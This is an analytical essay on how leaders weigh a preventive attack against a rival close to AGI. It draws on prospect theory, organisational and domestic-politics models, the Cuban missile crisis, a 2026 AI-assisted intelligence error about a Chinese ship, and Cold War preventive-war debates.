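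This result contradicts the rational model's claim that how a choice is described should not affect what people choose, but it applies to fewer decisions about a preventive attack than it may seem. In the disease question, the certain loss is two-thirds as large as the worst outcome, and the gamble has a two-thirds chance of producing that outcome. The question therefore resembles the row in which decline counts as −70, where prospect theory also predicts a gamble. It is weak evidence about a leader who thinks decline is a tenth as bad as nuclear war and puts the risk of war at 5 per cent.

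Research on Dutch members of parliament comes closer to that case. *Do politicians take risks like the rest of us?* (Linde and Vis, 2017) tested them with real-money gambles and hypothetical political situations. The politicians departed from the rational model in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people did. A later review of this work, *In “A League of Their Own?”* (Vis and Stolwijk, 2022), reports that the politicians were less prone than students to give too much weight to very small probabilities.

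This second finding implies that politicians could be less cautious. Without probability weighting, the threshold in the original case is about 13 per cent, so a leader who exaggerates small risks less than most people do would have a threshold between 6.6 and 13 per cent. Such a leader might weigh probabilities more accurately than most people and still be more willing to attack than a perfectly rational leader.

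*How politicians make decisions under risk* (Fatas, Neugebauer and Tamborero, 2007) also found that politicians violated the rational model. Framing affected their choices despite their political experience, but they were less inclined than students to gamble when facing losses. In the disease experiment, by contrast, politicians took at least as many risks as citizens. The results may differ because the studies asked different questions, or because one compared politicians with students and the other with representative samples of citizens.

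In a more recent experiment of their own, Vis and Stolwijk compared 211 Dutch local politicians with 260 students, mainly to see how they judged probabilities. Participants read a description of a woman who sounded like a feminist. Both groups tended to judge it more likely that she was a bank employee and an active feminist than that she was a bank employee, although a combination can't be more likely than one of its parts. Students made this mistake slightly more often. A leader who reasoned this way could find a detailed account of how a rival would use AGI to dominate the world more believable than the bare claim that the rival would become dominant. The leader's probability estimates would then be wrong even before the weighting that prospect theory describes.

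Vis and Stolwijk also discuss a meta-analysis by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who compared experiments on the public with matching experiments on politicians, officials and military personnel. The effects rarely differed much between the two groups. Where elites' attitudes differed from the public's, it was mostly because elites were older, better educated and more often male. These results are a good reason to expect framing to affect leaders. But nearly all the evidence comes from legislators and officials answering hypothetical questions, and none of the experiments tested a head of government deciding whether to attack a nuclear power.

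### Can an analyst choose the reference point afterwards?

Prospect theory cannot predict a leader's decision if the analyst chooses the reference point after seeing what the leader did. Suppose an attack carries a 4 per cent risk of nuclear war. If the leader attacks, the analyst can say that the leader was measuring outcomes from today's position and would tolerate a risk of up to 6.6 per cent. If the leader holds back, the analyst can say that the leader had already accepted decline and would tolerate a risk of only up to 1.7 per cent.

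Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that "no formal theory of framing is available", although they think researchers have learned a fair amount about how people frame choices. Vieider and Vis see after-the-fact explanation as a serious weakness of political research that uses prospect theory. They say most scholars have fitted models to past decisions and neglected predicting future ones, and they recommend building models step by step and using them to make such predictions.

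An analyst can avoid the problem by identifying the reference point before examining the decision. Plans, budgets and records of private discussions may show what position a government expected to hold, and they were written for purposes other than justifying an attack. Speeches are weaker evidence because a leader who has already decided to attack has reason to call the rival's progress an intolerable loss.

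In an experiment, Linde and Vis examined which reference point politicians use to judge gains and losses when a choice affects both their policies and their votes. Votes appeared to matter more. If national leaders are similar, a forecast based on the balance of power between the United States and China may rest on the wrong reference point. A leader could see the country falling behind and still feel secure if voters or colleagues weren't concerned.

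### Do choices about money apply to nuclear war?

The 1992 experiment used imaginary sums, mostly of $400 or less. Some economists have argued that loss aversion depends on the setting and disappears when stakes are small. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* (Bleichrodt, 2023) replies that their tests confuse loss aversion with the theory's other components. A test that separated them found significant loss aversion for both small and large stakes, with a coefficient between 1.25 and 1.45. That would put the threshold for a leader who had accepted decline at 3 to 4 per cent.

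Large payments don't seem to remove probability weighting either. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even for the largest prizes, the students valued a 5 per cent chance of winning at about three times its expected value. But these prizes were gains, and the researchers could hardly have asked the students to risk a comparable loss.

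No experiment can reproduce the stakes of nuclear war. The disease question at least involves lives, but participants know they are imaginary. A real leader might become so afraid of the worst outcome that its probability hardly mattered, or might find 100 million deaths too hard to imagine and give them too little weight. The 1992 parameters don't show which reaction is more likely, so predictions of which way a threshold moves are more reliable than predictions of its exact value.

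Participants in these experiments also usually know the odds. A leader who asks whether a strike on a data centre would bring nuclear retaliation will get vague or conflicting estimates. Tversky and Kahneman note that people treat vague odds differently from known ones and often prefer to bet on subjects they feel they understand. They suggest that different kinds of uncertain event may need different weighting formulas. A leader with long experience of the rival government might therefore be more willing than the standard formula predicts to gamble on its response, even if that experience was a poor guide to a crisis over AGI.

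### One person or many?

Prospect theory describes individuals, but a decision to attack would normally follow meetings of ministers, generals and intelligence chiefs. If they have different reference points, it isn't clear whose to use. Discussion might expose a misleading description of the choice, or strengthen it if everyone already shares it. Levy treated the step from individuals to groups as one of the main obstacles to using the theory in international relations.

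The objection is weaker when one person makes the final decision. The US president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and a leader who dominates a ruling party may have similar freedom in practice. But even these leaders hear about the choice from advisers. One may describe second place in AI as the loss of American leadership and another as the country's new normal, and both descriptions could be accurate. In the worked case, the threshold would be nearly four times as high if the president adopted the first adviser's reference point rather than the second's.

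## How do organisations and domestic politics change the choice?

The advisers who tell a president how bad it would be to lose the AGI race also run the agencies that collect the intelligence, write the attack plans and carry out the order. Allison (1968) argued in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that most explanations of foreign policy ignore these agencies, because journalists and scholars ask why "the Soviet Union" did something, as if a country were a person with reasons.

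### Allison's three models

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, used the name Model I for the practice of treating a state as a single rational actor. An analyst who uses this model works backwards from the action to the goal. For example, when two RAND specialists asked why the Soviet Union had put missiles in Cuba, they tested each possible motive against the details. They rejected the idea that Moscow was only probing American intentions, because a probe would not have needed the longer-range missiles, which were more expensive and more visible.

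In Model II, the same events are the output of large organisations following standard procedures. An analyst using it asks which organisations took part and what they had done in similar situations, since they will probably do much the same again.

Allison's Model III, bureaucratic politics, explains an action as the result of bargaining among officials who hold different posts and want different things. The outcome may be something none of them would have chosen. Model III is narrower than the domestic-politics model, which concerns the leader's hold on power.

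Allison compares the three to explanations of a chess game seen only on a screen. Most viewers would assume that one player was moving the pieces to win. After several games, they might suspect that separate teams controlled the rooks, bishops and pawns, each following its own routine. Or they might see a knight lost because a rook was not used to protect it, with no gain except that the rook became the king's main guard, and conclude that several players were competing for influence over the same side.

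An analyst applying Model II to an AGI race would ask which Chinese units have a plan for attacking data centres, who wrote it and what else it would hit, instead of asking whether China would strike. A government without such a plan would probably adapt one written for another purpose.

### Why careful organisations have accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied organisation theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). His argument does not depend on leaders being irrational. According to Stanford FSI's *Arms Control*, this school of thought holds that organisation theory is needed as well as deterrence theory because military organisations and civilian bureaucracies control nuclear weapons.

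Sagan compared two theories of dangerous technology. Supporters of "high reliability" theory believe that backup systems, training and learning from mistakes can make such a technology very safe. In his theory of "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow argued instead that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody fully foresees and that have too little time or slack to stop one failure from causing the next.

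American nuclear forces had never started an accidental war, which seemed to support the optimists, but Sagan found a long series of close calls in their records. Some safety measures had themselves caused problems, because an extra alarm or warning system can also give a false signal. Organisations also learned less from their mistakes than the optimists expected, partly because people who fear blame have reason to play down what went wrong.

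### The Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that American U-2 spy planes had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. He and a group of advisers, known as ExComm, debated in secret for most of a week. On 22 October he announced a naval blockade of Cuba and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

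A blockade was the rational choice because it showed resolve, left Khrushchev the next move and carried less immediate risk than an air strike. Kennedy still put the chance of disaster "between 1 out of 3 and even", according to Allison's 1969 article.

In the worked case, where nuclear war counts as −100, a rational leader would run a risk of that size only to avoid a loss of at least 33 to 50. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told colleagues early on that the missiles made little difference to the military balance. If the choice was rational, most of the loss must therefore have lain elsewhere, for example in what Khrushchev might try next in Berlin if Kennedy gave way. Kennedy may also have been thinking of any war with the Soviet Union, not only a nuclear one, which would reduce the loss needed to justify the risk.

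Allison used Model II to explain why the Soviets, who had shipped the missiles in great secrecy, then built the launch sites without camouflage. The units that built them were following the layout they used at home, where nobody had needed to hide anything. Ten days passed between the American decision to photograph western Cuba and the flight that found the missiles, and the air force and the CIA spent part of that time disputing who should fly it.

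Kennedy's advisers also lacked facts that would have changed their assessment of the risks. The CIA greatly underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba, of whom there were more than 40,000. It did not know that they had nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons, some of which they could have used against an invasion. Some advisers hoped for a small "surgical" air strike, but the air force's plan involved hundreds of sorties, and its commander would not promise to destroy every missile. A leader who asked for a limited strike on a rival's data centres might receive a similar plan.

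Meanwhile, forces on both sides came close to incidents that neither leader had ordered:

- **25 October:** A guard at an air-defence centre in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin set off the wrong alarm there, which sent pilots to nuclear-armed fighters. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.
- **26 October:** The air force went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile from a base in California where crews had just fitted nuclear warheads to other missiles.
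- **27 October:** A U-2 collecting air samples near the North Pole strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to protect it.
- **27 October:** American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to prepare the torpedo and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Witnesses disagree about how close he came to firing.
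- **28 October:** Radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. A test tape simulating an attack had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon.

During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers bargained over how to respond. The military chiefs wanted a large air strike. Several civilians initially did too, and the president leaned towards a strike at first. McNamara, the defence secretary, came to favour a blockade. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, argued that a surprise attack would resemble Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Over several days, the group moved towards the blockade.

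The Cuban missile crisis might have ended differently if it had moved faster. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that many of ExComm's most dangerous options came up in the early days and were later discarded. It also says that leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear when time is short. A leader with strong evidence that a rival's AGI was months away would probably have time for several rounds of argument, but might have only minutes to decide after an attack had begun.

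**The president's own position.** Congressional elections were due in November, and Republicans had been accusing Kennedy of weakness over Cuba. In September he had publicly warned Moscow against putting offensive weapons there. On the first day of the crisis, he told his advisers that he should have said he didn't care. Robert Kennedy later wrote that he had told his brother that failing to act would have got him impeached. Domestic politics also helps to explain why Kennedy kept his promise to remove US missiles from Turkey secret, even from most of ExComm.

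In *Prospect Theory and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2001), the political scientist Mark Haas used American and Soviet records to estimate how the leaders saw the costs, benefits and chances of success of their main options. He compared their decisions with the predictions of expected-utility theory and prospect theory, and judged that prospect theory better predicted the most important ones. Both leaders took large risks to avoid a loss. Khrushchev feared for an ally and faced American superiority in long-range missiles, while Kennedy faced a sudden setback close to home.

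The 1992 formulas make less difference here than that contrast suggests. A prospect-theory leader who measured outcomes from the position before the missiles arrived would accept a risk of between one in three and one in two to avoid a loss of about 30 to 41, instead of 33 to 50. Kennedy would still have had to see missiles in Cuba as a very large loss. Haas's records can show that he did, but analysts applying the theory to a future AGI crisis will not have secret recordings of the discussions.

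Each model explains some of the events, so it is hard to say that the crisis supports any one of them. *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Bernstein's review of the 1999 edition of Allison's book, written with Philip Zelikow, concluded that the book neither explained the crisis nor resolved some of the first edition's conceptual problems. Another early critic, Stephen Krasner, objected that presidents choose their advisers and decide whom to listen to, so blaming the bureaucracy lets them off too lightly. Kennedy's choice of a blockade against the chiefs' advice supports Krasner, but the stray U-2 and the submarine are much harder to attribute to Kennedy or Khrushchev.

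### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, people across the US military received a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

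Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, recounts the events as CNN's sources described them. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship and military aircraft took off before officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and halted the operation.

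The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because the familiar format apparently made the answer look like ordinary intelligence. A tentative answer from a chatbot might have prompted questions. According to Schuler, military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems with different safety procedures, and have no single standard for checking what the systems produce. Readers may not make up for this by checking the output themselves. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research that found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and may rely on a model's judgement even when they know it is wrong.

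The evidence comes from four anonymous sources. One of them said that the report "almost started a war", and Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, treats the incident as one that could have led to human extinction. For that to happen, the Americans would have had to board the ship, China to respond with force, and both governments to keep escalating. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not say what the ship was carrying or where it was going, which makes it harder to judge how Beijing would have reacted.

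Optimists and pessimists about organisations can both cite this case. A human check caught the mistake in time, as high-reliability theory would predict, but only after the aircraft had taken off. For a leader considering an attack on an AGI project, the most worrying detail is that the error concerned physical cargo that the crew could have opened and inspected. A chatbot's mistaken inference about a rival's unreleased algorithms would be much harder to check.

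Organisations can make comparable errors without AI. During the same war, an American missile hit an Iranian elementary school, and critics suspected AI was responsible. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who said people were responsible.

FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) argues that Chinese subordinates filter intelligence to fit what their leaders expect, which may give those leaders false confidence in their forces. If the leaders expected the United States to seek dominance through AGI, subordinates might likewise pass on mostly evidence that it was about to succeed.

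### Adding accidents to the worked case

Suppose advisers tell the leader in the worked case that an attack carries a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war. That is below the threshold of 10 per cent, so a rational leader attacks. But the advisers have considered only deliberate retaliation. There are two other ways the attack could lead to nuclear war, each with a probability of 4 per cent: the rival's warning system might mistake the raid for a nuclear strike, or a local commander might fire without orders. If the three are independent, the total risk is:

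1 − (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.96) ≈ 12.4%

The leader should now hold back, even though the leader's values have not changed and nobody has lied. The advisers answered the question they were asked but left out the risks that no single agency was responsible for estimating.

Accidents are a reason for restraint only to the extent that an attack makes them more likely. The calculation assumes that holding back carries no risk of them. If accepting decline also carried both 4 per cent risks, perhaps because a weakening state puts its forces on higher alert, holding back would carry a 7.8 per cent risk of nuclear war and be worth about −17.1. The attack is worth −12.4, so the leader should then attack after all.

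Bad intelligence about the rival also changes the result. If there is only an even chance that the rival is close to a decisive advantage, the expected loss from holding back is 5 instead of 10, and the threshold falls to 5 per cent. A leader whose agencies reported the breakthrough as certain would accept twice as much risk as the evidence justified.

### Are wars ever accidents?

In *The Causes of War* (1973), the historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that leaders begin wars deliberately rather than by accident, although they often misjudge how long and bloody a war will be. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg makes a similar case in his *Foreign Affairs* essay *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024). He argues that an incident may cause a crisis, but leaders then choose whether to escalate, and they have often chosen not to.

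The collision of an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter off the coast of China in April 2001 supports this view. The Chinese pilot died and China held the American crew for 11 days, but the two governments settled the matter with a carefully worded letter. The Cuban crisis is a stronger example. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot without permission from Moscow. ExComm had already agreed to attack an anti-aircraft site if this happened, but Kennedy decided to wait.

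The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz thought nuclear weapons would make leaders even more careful. According to The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, he held that the chance of a major war between nuclear-armed states "approaches zero" because the risks deter everyone. Sagan, who debated him on this, expected deterrence to fail eventually.

The lack of an accidental nuclear war so far does little to settle the argument. If ten independent incidents had each carried a 4 per cent chance of starting one, there would still have been a 66 per cent chance that none did. Leaders can also stop an escalation only if the decision reaches them. If the Soviet submarine had fired its torpedo, Kennedy would have faced a nuclear attack with no quick way of finding out that Khrushchev had not ordered it.

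In the worked case, the disagreement is about the size of the two additional risks. If leaders stopped half of the accidents from becoming nuclear wars, each 4 per cent risk would fall to 2 per cent. The total would be 8.8 per cent, and attacking would again be rational. Whether a rational leader should attack can therefore depend on whether Sagan or Lin-Greenberg is right, even when everyone agrees on the value of the stakes and the odds of deliberate retaliation.

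Blainey's view is also consistent with decisions based on bad information. American officers would have boarded the Chinese ship deliberately, and their reasons would have been sound if the report had been true.

### The price of backing down

The domestic-politics model starts from the fact that some outcomes harm leaders personally. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) gives the best-known version. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down looks weak or incompetent to people at home, who may punish the leader. Fearon called this an audience cost. Because this makes bluffing risky, a public threat can convince a rival that the leader means it. Fearon expected democratic leaders to face higher audience costs, and so to send clearer signals.

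Michael Tomz tested part of the theory in 2007 by asking Americans about an imaginary president responding to an invasion abroad. Some read that the president stayed out of the conflict, while others read that the president threatened to intervene and then did not. Disapproval was 16 percentage points higher in the second group, although the invader succeeded in both stories.

Historians and political scientists who look for the same effect in real crises have found less of it. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that leaders usually avoid threats clear enough to trap them, and that the public cares more about whether a policy works than whether it matches earlier statements. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises and found little sign that audience costs decided any of them. Experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz suggest that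 even a president who has made a clear threat can reduce the backlash from backing down by explaining that new information justified it.

A president who vowed that China would never be first to AGI would make an attack somewhat more likely, but could probably still decide against it. Intelligence on AI is so uncertain that the president could nearly always cite some new finding to justify a change of mind.

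### Gambling to stay in power

The prospect of losing office can also distort a leader's decisions without any threat. George Downs and David Rocke's *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994) models voters who know less than their leader and so cannot tell whether a decision to fight was sensible. Voters can discourage reckless wars by removing leaders who lose. But a leader who is already losing a war expects to be removed anyway and has little more to lose personally. Escalation that offers even a small chance of victory then becomes attractive, even if it harms the country on average.

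Hein Goemans's *War and Punishment* (2000) compares what happens to the leaders of three kinds of regime after they lose a war. Democratic leaders tend to lose office but can expect to live freely afterwards. Highly repressive dictators can often survive a modest defeat. Leaders of partly repressive regimes are in the most danger, because they have made enemies they cannot suppress. Even a modest defeat may lead to exile, prison or death, so they have reason to fight on for a victory large enough to save them. Goemans's main example is Germany, whose rulers expanded their war aims during the First World War as their prospects worsened.

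In *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Goemans and Giacomo Chiozza later studied when leaders from 1919 to 2003 started conflicts. They found that how a leader might lose power matters more than how likely the loss is. Leaders in danger of a coup or revolt were more likely to start a conflict, but those who merely expected to lose an election were not. On this evidence, a president who expected to lose an election over AI would be less likely to start a conflict than an autocrat who feared arrest.

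These findings need adjusting for the AGI case. Most of the leaders in these studies faced conventional wars, which some could win with acceptable losses. Few leaders could hope to save themselves through nuclear war. Decline through AGI might also be gradual or ambiguous enough for a government to describe it as success, whereas battlefield defeat is hard to hide.

### The worked case with a career at stake

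Suppose the leader values staying in office at 20, twice the harm that decline does to the country, and expects to lose office after either decline or nuclear war. Decline is now worth −30 to the leader and nuclear war −120. A successful attack is still worth 0, so the threshold rises to 30/120, or 25 per cent. The leader will accept two and a half times the risk as before, although the country's interests have not changed.

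Domestic politics can also favour restraint. If the leader loses 5 at home even when an attack avoids nuclear war, perhaps because of casualties or a fall in the stock market, the threshold drops to 5/95, or about 5.3 per cent.

| What the leader personally expects | Decline | Nuclear war | Successful attack | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personal effect | −10 | −100 | 0 | 10% |
| Decline and war both cost an office worth 20 | −30 | −120 | 0 | 25% |
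| Decline and war both cost freedom or life, worth 60 | −70 | −160 | 0 | About 44% |
| Only war costs an office worth 20 | −10 | −120 | 0 | About 8.3% |
| Even a successful attack costs 5 at home | −10 | −100 | −5 | About 5.3% |

The third row represents the kind of leader Goemans describes. The fourth represents a leader whose colleagues or voters would tolerate second place in AI, so attacking would put a secure position at risk. To predict an attack, an analyst has to know both how badly a leader wants to stay in power and which outcomes would end that leader's career.

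### Which autocracies fight?

Jessica Weeks found that lumping all autocracies together hides large differences between them. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), she sorted them by two questions: whether one person dominates the regime, and whether its elite is civilian or military. This gives four types:

- **Machines** are civilian regimes in which other members of the elite can hold the leader to account.
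- **Juntas** are military regimes with the same constraint.
- **Bosses** are civilians who dominate their regimes.
- **Strongmen** are military rulers who do so.

Weeks then compared how often each type started military disputes between 1946 and 1999. Machines were no more likely to start them than democracies, but the other three types were. She argues that machines are more restrained because their officials can remove a leader who starts a foolish war and, as civilians, have less faith in force than soldiers do. Bosses and strongmen escape such punishment, and often reached power through violence. In earlier work, Weeks argued that elites who can remove a leader can also impose audience costs, so some autocrats can make threats about as credible as a democratic leader's.

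Forecasts about China thus depend on how much power its leader has over the rest of the party elite. Mao Zedong was a boss, while the leaders in the decades after his death ran something much closer to a machine. Xi Jinping has moved the country back towards personal rule. In 2018 China's legislature abolished the presidency's two-term limit, and in October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that commands the armed forces. If Xi is now a boss, Weeks's results imply a higher risk of conflict. But he would also be less likely to lose power over a setback in AI, which weakens one of the motives for a desperate attack.

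### What leaders bring with them

Leaders in the same office also differ from one another. For *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis collected the life histories of more than 2,000 leaders who held power between 1875 and 2004. Those who had served in the military without seeing combat were among the most likely to start conflicts. The book suggests that such leaders learned to see force as a normal tool but never experienced the harm it does. Former rebels were also more likely to take risks with force.

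Xi fits the first description loosely, since he was an aide to a defence minister from 1979 to 1982 and saw no combat. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been at the front in the Second World War, and both drew back in 1962. But it is easy to find something in a leader's biography that fits a decision already made. The statistical patterns are averages over many leaders and conflicts, and countries do not choose leaders at random. A country that expects war may prefer a soldier, so the danger may partly explain the leader's background. These findings are better used to adjust a forecast slightly than to predict what one person would do in an unprecedented crisis.

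### Who can order or block an attack?

In both the United States and China, one person can order a nuclear launch. The US president needs no approval from Congress, the defence secretary or the military chiefs. Officers check that the order comes from the president and may refuse one they believe is illegal, but nobody else has a formal veto. AI Frontiers reports that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has this authority, a post Xi holds while also leading the party.

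Both governments have also said that people must make the decision. AI Frontiers cites the American defence act for 2025, which calls for keeping a human in the loop, and a 2024 agreement between Presidents Xi and Biden that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Neither measure would have prevented the incident with the Chinese ship, because people made every decision in it.

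A preventive attack on an AI project would more likely begin with sabotage, a cyberattack or conventional missiles, and the US and Chinese systems differ more in how they control these. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and a 1973 law requires the president to report the use of force within 48 hours and to stop after 60 days, or 90 at most, unless Congress approves. But presidents have ordered many strikes without asking first, and a raid on data centres could be over, with nuclear retaliation under way, before Congress votes. China's constitution gives decisions on war and peace to the legislature, but the Communist Party controls the legislature, so the real constraint on Xi is any resistance that senior party members and generals dare to offer.

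Informal obstacles may matter more than legal ones. An American president would need lawyers, planners and commanders to prepare a strike, and any of them could object, delay or leak. Members of Congress and the courts could challenge the decision afterwards. But these people can slow a president down only if the president consults them, and players in RAND exercises on AI crises bypassed the normal process. Chinese officials have fewer protections if they object, and recent purges give them more reason to keep quiet. Xi may therefore face less resistance than an American president if he orders an attack, but he may also have more trouble learning beforehand whether it would work.

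Subordinates can also try to prevent a war by acting on their own. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the US was not about to attack, because American intelligence indicated that Beijing feared it was. Milley later told the Senate that he was certain President Trump did not intend to attack and that his task was to convey that. Critics accused him of undermining civilian control.

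## What have leaders done when a rival was about to overtake them?

Governments have sometimes attacked a rival to stop it growing stronger, and have often considered attacking but held back. How much we can learn about an AGI race from these decisions depends largely on whether the rival had nuclear weapons. No government is known to have started a preventive war against a nuclear-armed state.

### Japan in 1941

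In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. The United States froze Japan's assets and in effect cut off its oil, about four-fifths of which came from America. The navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told the emperor that Japan's oil stocks would last two years, or 18 months in a war. To get the oil back, Japan would have had to withdraw from Indochina and from China, where it had been fighting since 1937.

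The naval balance was also about to shift against Japan. Its fleet was about 70 per cent as strong as the American one in late 1941, but Congress had approved a large shipbuilding programme, and Japanese planners expected the figure to fall to about 30 per cent by 1944. At a conference with the emperor in November, the prime minister, Hideki Tojo, said he feared that Japan would be a "third-class nation" within two or three years if it waited. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor a month later.

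These men hoped to seize the oil of South-East Asia, fortify the Pacific and hold out until the Americans agreed to negotiate. Few of them expected to conquer the United States. In August, young officials at a government research institute had simulated such a war and predicted that Japan would lose. Tojo, then war minister, replied that wars don't go according to plan, and that in 1904 Japan had not expected to beat Russia either.

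Tojo's predecessor, Fumimaro Konoe, was the main opponent of war and wanted to meet President Roosevelt and offer concessions. The army refused to leave China. Navy leaders privately doubted they could win a long war, but would not say so plainly in front of the army and left the decision to Konoe, who resigned in October.

A rational state in Japan's position had good reason to fight early if it was going to fight at all. The rational model is less able to explain why Japan's leaders preferred a probable defeat to a withdrawal that would have left the country independent and with one of the world's three largest navies. Prospect theory explains this better, because Tojo measured losses against the empire Japan held in 1941, including conquests only a few years old, so withdrawal looked almost as bad as defeat. The organisational model explains why nobody with authority told the cabinet clearly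 that the navy expected to lose.

### The American debate about the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

The United States alone had atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The commitment problem should have been severe in those years, because the American advantage was clearly temporary. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who voiced the argument for attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb.

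According to the historian Gian Gentile, the idea was also widespread among American military thinkers, but it conflicted with a strong national ideal of never striking first, so its supporters tended to be cryptic. When the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said openly in an August 1950 speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, the State Department disowned him. A week later the air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bases in a week.

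NSC-68, a secret US policy paper of April 1950, warned that by 1954 the Soviet Union might have enough bombs for a devastating surprise attack. But it rejected preventive war, arguing that an American attack probably would not force Moscow to surrender or stop Soviet troops from overrunning much of Europe, and that many Americans would find it morally repugnant.

The monopoly had also been weaker than it looked, since the United States had only 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948. By 1954 it had well over a thousand, and the debate over preventive war revived. A study group for the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested that the United States consider whether to bring on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected on principle. President Eisenhower had worried privately in 1953 about the cost of deterrence, but in August 1954 he told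 reporters that he would not listen to anyone who seriously proposed preventive war. By early 1955 official policy ruled it out.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* concludes that the proposal never got a serious hearing, chiefly because Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting wars. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, who traced the debate in *A Wasting Asset* (1988), sees more support for the idea. According to a review discussion on the scholarly network H-Diplo, he thinks the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars had thought. The study group's proposal and Eisenhower's private doubts support his view, although both presidents still decided against preventive war.

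The rational model accounts for most of the United States' decision not to attack the Soviet Union first. When Soviet retaliation would have been weakest, the United States had too few bombs to be confident of winning, and by the time it had enough, the Soviet Union could retaliate. But moral aversion also seems to have mattered, and an analyst could not have inferred how strong it was from the military balance.

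### The United States and China's bomb, 1961 to 1964

One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA in January 1963 that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified records to reconstruct what the government then did.

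In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed options against China's nuclear programme, from propaganda and blockade to a tactical nuclear strike. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, had a reputation as a hawk but called overt force "unrealistic" unless the Soviet Union cooperated. In July Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained, and that the countries without them shouted the loudest.

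Kennedy then heard a proposal from Taiwan to land commandos at the nuclear sites. He asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men could get that far without being shot down, and said he wanted no repeat of the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. In December, after his death, the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. The plan required so many sorties that the Chiefs proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

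The most effective opponent of an attack was Robert Johnson, a State Department planner. In an October 1963 study, he argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of military power in Asia, because the United States could destroy China but China could not destroy the United States. In April 1964 he studied ways of attacking and estimated that a strike would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. He thought it might also miss undiscovered sites and could lead China to retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

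Robert Johnson changed the estimate of how bad a nuclear China would be more than the estimate of the risk. On the scale of the worked case, an official who rated a nuclear China at −30 would accept a 30 per cent risk of nuclear war to prevent it, while one who rated it at −2 would accept only 2 per cent. These figures are invented, but officials did disagree in this way. Bundy complained that a State Department paper based on Johnson's work "defused the issue too much".

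American intelligence was wrong about the programme throughout. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, so they concentrated on a plant at Baotou that they mistook for a plutonium reactor. They thought the uranium plant at Lanzhou was behind schedule, but it had already produced material for a weapon. In August 1964 they predicted that the test would come after the end of the year. Planners considered a commando raid on Baotou alone feasible, but it would have left Lanzhou running.

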